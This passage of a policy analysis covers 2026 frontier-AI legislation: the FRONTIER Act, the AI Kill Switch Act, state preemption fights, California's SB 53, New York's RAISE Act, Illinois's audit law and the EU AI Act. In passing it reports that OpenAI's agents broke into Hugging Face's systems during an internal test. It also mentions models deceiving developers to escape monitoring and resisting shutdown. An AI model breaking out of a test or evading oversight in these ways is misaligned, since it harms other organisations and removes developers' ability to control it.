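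By September 2026, members of the next Congress had introduced dozens more bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs on 16 September, so Saxena's count evidently leaves out bills about AI's infrastructure.

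The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, first introduced it in June 2024, and the House passed the final version 409 to 2. Teenage victims and the president's wife had campaigned for it, and several large technology companies supported it. But it imposes duties mainly on people who post images and the sites that host them, and almost none on AI developers, so its passage is weak evidence that Congress could pass a law on frontier models.

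Congress has also put smaller AI measures into the annual defence bill. The December 2025 bill allowed the government to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies and required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the military implications of much more advanced AI.

### The fight over state laws

The most heated votes and negotiations were over whether states could regulate AI. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. Such bills must deal mainly with money, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. Republican governors objected, and a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium,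 as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Even Cruz voted for removal once his side had clearly lost. Senators refused to suspend state laws for ten years with nothing in their place, but many might have accepted preemption in return for a federal standard.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the defence bill and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It instructed a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute overrides it. The funding threat can sway only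 states that want the money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The case for one national rulebook is serious. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate is much less convincing, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist, using the group's own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI.

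Most opponents of preemption fear that a national rulebook would be weak, but don't object to having one. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Some Republicans, including Blackburn, have tried to address that worry by proposing regulation and preemption together. Loring's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) calls Blackburn's proposal the most ambitious attempt yet at unified federal governance of AI.

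### The FRONTIER Act, from draft to rewrite

The bill that came closest to such a bargain began as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it on 4 June 2026 as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft covered workforce training and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. It would have placed new federal duties on developers and, in return, barred states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

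Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against state laws.

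On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties as developers get bigger. In the table below, the revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it.

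| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; pay for a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
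| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to judge whether safety measures are adequate |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write minimum standards for the frameworks and license the verifiers. The minimum standards would go well beyond California's law, which lets each developer write its own framework without a government minimum. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the penalty for most violations at up to $1 million a day.

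The bill would also let the commerce secretary halt the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by other means. That would protect companies from improvised orders, which looks sensible after the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic, but it could also limit the government's response to an emergency the drafters had not foreseen.

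Two other provisions look weak. The verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer could use this test to defend a very dangerous model by predicting large enough medical or economic benefits. And the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling as fast as the estimates Barnett cites suggest, dangerous models will drop below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

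### What the preemption clause covers

The June draft of the bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call still described the bill that way in September, but the July text is narrower and has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't single out developers.

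Courts would have some difficulty applying the clause. Trahan's office says it targets California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law. All three already exist, so it is unclear what effect the word "new" has. The clause also appears to cover anyone who builds an AI model, however small. A state might then be unable to require a small developer to report a security incident, even though the federal bill would not require a report either. A court might avoid that result by giving weight to the word "frontier" in the clause's subheadings.

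The bill's timing is also a problem, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the text sets no such delay for the ban on state rules. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the auditing institute AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

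By 9 September the House had only referred the bill to two committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). On 19 November, after her party had won control of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a new version. It would make the federal protections a minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep laws with stronger ones. It would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

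Trahan's rewrite should make the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House but harder to enact. Preemption was the main thing the bill offered companies and Republicans who dislike regulation. A federal floor, which states can exceed, would leave companies with most of the patchwork of state laws they complain about. Disagreement over preemption also helped stop the general privacy bill in 2022. One possible compromise would be a federal ceiling with high standards and an expiry date, but members would have to trust Congress to renew it.

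### A kill switch that might miss the breach

The FRONTIER Act's closest rival is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow a system down or turn it off. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day.

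The sponsors introduced the bill just after the Hugging Face breach became public, but it might not have applied to that breach. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, and they used an unreleased model.

The testing exclusion has a good reason behind it, since testers deliberately provoke models into bad behaviour and the department would learn little from a report every time they succeeded. But the drafters could have excluded only incidents that stay inside the test environment. A model that breaks into another company's computers has done real damage, even if it happened during a test. Leaving out unreleased models is harder to justify, because a developer can run its most capable system internally for months before selling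 it.

The bill's revenue test could create another gap. The law would apply only if a company had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and a newly released model has no earnings from that year. If regulators treated each model as a separate system, developers might replace some models before the law covered them. Treating a product such as ChatGPT as one system would mostly solve this.

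The FRONTIER Act would probably handle a case like Hugging Face better. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of a model, even during a test. The only exception is for models that deceive their developer during an evaluation designed to make them do so. The bill also lets the government restrict models that a company uses only internally.

### Three other approaches

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who ran the Senate's first AI hearings, published an outline in September 2023 that called for an independent body to license advanced AI. Their later bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". The Energy Department is a reasonable choice because its national laboratories employ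 scientists who can handle classified work on nuclear weapons.

The Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, was writing a different bill with Klobuchar. They had not published it by mid-September, but aides said it built on a bill that the two senators got through committee in the previous Congress. That bill relied mainly on companies certifying that their riskiest systems met federal standards. Cruz was also working on the new version, and Cantwell was not part of the negotiations. Thune's sponsorship gave the bill an advantage because he largely decides what the Senate votes on, but he said only that they would see "if it gets any traction".

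Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took the opposite approach. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 23 September 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the bill would pause advanced AI development until the new department existed.

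According to the law firm, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If a system needs only one of these abilities to qualify, the ban could cover models that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, because those models speed up research and have broken into other companies' computers. If it needs all of them, a developer might stay within the law by making sure people can shut its system down. Even people who agree with Sanders about the danger can't know what the bill prohibits until this is settled.

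Between them, these proposals would put AI under the Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy Department, or a new department. The choice affects how much of the oversight the public would see. Trahan prefers Commerce because she thinks oversight there would be more open than in a national security agency. The choice also affects which congressional committees would have power over AI, which makes it harder for members to unite behind one bill.

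### Where the bills got stuck

Trump was the most important obstacle. When developers warned of serious dangers in September 2026, he called the issue a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He does accept some oversight, and days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared, he had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. But the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That position weakens a bill's chances well before it reaches his desk, because few Republicans want to spend months on a bill that their own president may veto.

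Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also preferred to leave safety to the companies. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September. He argued that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. This is a reasonable objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, but not to the FRONTIER Act or the Kill Switch Act, which would not impose a moratorium. In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he saw no proposal that was going to get a vote.

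Committees also cause delay. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. They have a point, because a new panel would have to build knowledge of banking or health care that existing committees already have. But without one, a broad AI bill may need the agreement of several chairs who each want to control it.

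Commentators often blame the Senate's 60-vote rule when bills fail, and it does stop popular ones. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have state regulators consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, although 57 senators were in favour and 43 against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

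The leading frontier AI bills never reached the floor, so the immediate obstacle was the leaders who control the schedule, not the 60-vote rule. The rule may still have hurt the bills indirectly, because leaders are reluctant to spend several days on a bill they expect to fail. Senator Kennedy tried to get around the problem by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul's objection alone was enough to block him.

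An energy bill shows that the obstacles can be overcome. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September 2026. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reported that the Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 20 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Congress took less than three months to pass it. Trump had promised to sign it, and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) gave 4 December as the expected date.

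The energy bill speeds up federal approval for data centres, power lines, pipelines and mines. It also directs the federal energy regulator to make large data centres pay for the electricity infrastructure they need (Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026)). Environmental groups and several tribes opposed the bill. Congress had argued about energy permits for years, so three months understates the work involved. Still, Congress passed a complicated and disputed bill quickly when leaders scheduled it, both parties gained something and the president wanted it. The frontier bills lacked the president's support and, mostly, the leaders' too. The energy bill, the first big bill on AI's infrastructure to clear this Congress, will help companies build more of that infrastructure.

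### What the 2026 elections changed

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. According to Lau and colleagues, the majorities are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 2027 Democrats will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills reach the floor and control subpoena power. The leaders who spoke in favor of self-regulation will no longer control the schedule.

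Two of the people who gain influence, Cantwell and Lieu, want much stricter rules. Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her framework calls for enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. House Democrats chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post. In December 2025 he had accepted that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". By November 2026 he was saying he would reject any federal limit on how strict state rules could be, and he was drafting a testing and auditing bill with minimum requirements that states could exceed.

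Democrats can investigate without Trump's consent, so hearings will probably change first. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Compliance is voluntary for now. Committees will be able to use subpoenas from January, but permanently requiring developers to report future incidents would still take a statute.

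Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. They would need four Republican senators just to end a filibuster, or more if any Democrats defected. The National Law Review article predicts that Democrats will disagree over whether to license AI companies, charter them as the government charters banks, tax them or make them liable for harm. Trahan, for example, has also drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person.

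The old Congress also had very little time left. When members returned after the elections, they had to finish the defence bill and fund the government beyond 11 December. Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed in the same weeks, but it was still in committee in late November. Unless it becomes law before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

### Chip limits and the defence bill

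Limits on selling AI chips to China had a better chance, because supporters could attach them to the defence bill. They had tried this in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers first. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump, and the final bill left the measure out. Soon afterwards the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

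A year later, the politics had shifted. Nvidia was at the centre of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer suspected of helping Chinese buyers get restricted chips. Members of both parties circulated several proposed additions to the 2027 defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors go. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip limits, and Thune called new limits highly probable.

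As with the drug laws, the bills existed before a scandal made them hard to oppose. It also helped that the limits appeal to members who worry about China, including many who dislike regulating American companies. The bills would not check how American developers test their models. They matter to frontier safety mainly because chip tracking could become part of the monitoring that Barnett thinks any future international limit on AI training would need.

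Using a must-pass bill reduces legitimacy. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A few senior members usually settle the differences in private, and the rest then vote on the whole package. During those private negotiations, the senior members can drop a provision without anyone having to vote against it, as happened to the GAIN AI Act.

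On 1 December Huang testified behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. He accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, but said the company had followed the law. Two days later The Business Times still treated the extent of the new limits as an open question. If Congress includes the limits in the defence bill, Trump can block them only by vetoing the entire bill. He vetoed that year's defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

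## Where laws were passed: American states and the European Union

While Congress debated, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union enacted laws on frontier models. The three states mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, whereas the EU can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. The statutes include dates, deadlines and penalties, so they are good evidence on speed and enforcement, but not on whether developers will comply. California's law has been in force for less than a year, the EU gained its main enforcement powers in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start to apply in January 2027.

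### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required a developer, before training such a model, to write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check and to be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or deployed it internally.

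Under the bill, developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state's Attorney General could have sued those that failed to take reasonable care. Unlike the licensing that Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate a year earlier, the bill did not require an official to approve a model before release. But it included much of the rest of what the 2023 witnesses had asked for, such as tests before release, yearly independent audits and the shut-off mechanism that Stuart Russell wanted.

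The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. A state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, with the board's approval, so the law could keep up with the technology without a new vote. One seat would have gone to someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

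The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber, and the Assembly vote was six short. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

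In his veto message, Newsom said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used for anything risky. The first objection is serious, since the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. But the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, so it should have troubled him more if he was worried about small developers. The two bills differed most in how much they required of large developers.

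### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments and report incidents. It compared what AI companies privately know about their models to tobacco companies' private knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It also advised lawmakers to make sure they could replace computing power as the measure of which models to cover, as well as change the threshold.

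Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 53 that January and amended it to follow the report. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the result "very light-touch" and lists what he gave up as the bill advanced. Amendments removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Developers' assessments of the risks from their internal use of models became confidential.

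The table compares the vetoed bill with the law as signed, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training; had to meet a duty of reasonable care | Large developers publish their own framework and follow it |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban; developer publishes a report on each new model |
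| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including theft or escape of a model that raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; theft or loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured |
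| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Computing clusters | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Penalties | After harm or imminent danger, up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

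Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers survived in weaker forms, but the audits, the shut-off mechanism and the ban on dangerous releases did not. This is partly because the legislature mostly required what the companies were doing anyway. According to the text of SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

That still has some value, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, and so can't quietly drop a safeguard when a competitor gets ahead. It can rewrite the framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. This is one of the few provisions in any of these laws aimed at models the public has not seen. SB 1047 had no equivalent schedule of reports.

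The law's worst weakness is its definition of a critical safety incident. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a frontier model, the developer has no duty to report the theft unless it leads to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and by then nobody can recover every copy. The same condition applies to loss of control. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the committee's analysis, earlier drafts covered more incidents, and later amendments restricted some categories to cases of actual harm.

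Enforcement also has a gap. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can seek it.

Without the audits, California also had no rule about who was fit to check developers' safety work. Two bills still before the legislature in 2026 addressed this. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state approve private organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and its early versions gave some protection from lawsuits to developers that passed. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Protection from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to accept checks voluntarily, but also a reason to pick the most lenient verifier.

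### New York's weaker duties and stronger regulator

Lawmakers also narrowed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. It originally required developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill in June, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The version they passed still banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that.

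*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that Hochul wanted changes to the bill after lobbying from the technology industry. She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the main effects are that the heavier duties now fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, as in California, and the maximum fines are a tenth of what they were. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the financial stakes "modest". The amendment also appears to have removed the ban on dangerous releases, since DLA Piper (2026) found the three state laws very similar in substance except for Illinois's audits.

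Even so, New York will probably have a more capable overseer than California. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets the department write rules. The department can consider requiring further reports from developers without a new statute. Large developers must register with the state every two years and pay a proportionate share of the office's costs, so the office won't depend entirely on the state budget. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

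The department usually supervises banks and insurers. It has experience overseeing companies that know far more about their own risks than it does, and since 2017 it has required them to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. It will still have to hire people who understand frontier models, competing for them with the companies it oversees.

### Illinois and the audits

The Illinois law began in January 2025 as SB 315, a senator's bill to make technical changes to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Senators later replaced the whole text with an AI bill and passed it on 21 May 2026. The legislature gave its final approval on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026),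 and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Reusing an old bill saves time, but it can leave the public less time to read the new text.

Legislators could move quickly because they copied most of the text. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the bill was modelled on the California and New York laws. Many of its definitions match California's word for word, including the definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois developers will have 72 hours to report such an incident, but, as in California, the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

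Illinois added the independent audit that legislators in California and New York had dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a broader shift from self-reporting to verification.

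The audit is an advance, but a limited one, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, not whether its models are safe. A developer could write a weak framework, follow it exactly and pass. The law also lets the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions can protect trade secrets, but they can also make technical claims hard to check.

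State officials may not see the full report either. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General read an unredacted copy on request, but Illinois gives its Attorney General and emergency management agency access "with redactions". Another clause in the Illinois law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to have one sometimes. A company and the state could easily go to court over which clause takes precedence.

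In Illinois, the duty to write and follow a safety framework also starts later than some summaries suggest. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits a year later, but the statute delays the framework duty until January 2028 as well. During 2027, the state will mainly receive incident reports, reports on new models, summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, and disclosure statements about those developers' owners and contacts. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This requirement somewhat resembles a licence, but the agency cannot refuse permission because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

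The maximum penalty for failing to conduct an audit or violating a framework is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

### How the European Union came to regulate models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A model that could write poems, code and legal advice didn't fit these categories because it had no single intended use.

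Both bodies that had to agree on the text tried to fix this. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. The European Parliament adopted more detailed rules for such models in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The negotiators reached a compromise that December after three days of talks.

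Under the compromise, all providers of general-purpose models must document how they made them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Regulators can also consider a model's abilities and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold unless the Parliament or Council objects. California's expert group admired the system's flexibility, according to the committee's analysis.

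The Act leaves the practical details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, who asked the US Senate in 2023 to introduce licensing, led one of the groups working on the code's safety chapter. Companies that sign the code must give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model before release and, with some exceptions, have outside experts evaluate the model. They have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. They must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

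The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code shares a weakness with the American laws, because developers propose their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but in Europe the AI Office can reject those criteria.

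The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the code appeared, but for a year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

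The EU has thus gone further on enforcement than any American state, but the Act's duties generally apply only to models that a company offers in Europe. They may not cover a model that a developer in San Francisco uses only for its own research. For such a model, the confidential summaries that California requires, and that Illinois will require from 2027, may be the main information any of these governments receives about its risks.

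### How long each law took

The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. By late 2025 the bodies writing the technical standards were far behind schedule, and companies complained that they could not comply until the standards were finished. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. They postponed the duties on high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. The amendments took about eight months to pass, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over frontier models.

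The table shows the number of months from each proposal to the date when authorities could enforce the duty. The Illinois count starts in May 2026, when the Senate passed the new text, so it leaves out some drafting time.

| Law | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Duty enforceable | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | 22 |
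| Illinois SB 315: incident reports | By May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | At least 7 |
| Illinois SB 315: frameworks and audits | By May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2028 | At least 19 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 87 |

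These times depend heavily on the starting point. California had already debated most of SB 53's subjects in SB 1047, and counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024 nearly doubles the state's time, to 23 months. For the EU's rules on models, counting from the Council's additions in December 2022 shortens the time from 63 months to 44. That is still much longer than any of the states took, though the AI Act is also a far larger law, covering areas from hiring to border control.

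The states moved quickly partly because they required less. A requirement to publish a framework can take effect within months, since the large developers already have one. Audits require expertise that takes time to develop, so Illinois allowed about a year and a half. The EU found that even three years' notice was not enough for high-risk systems when the technical standards were late.

### Why these legislatures and not others?

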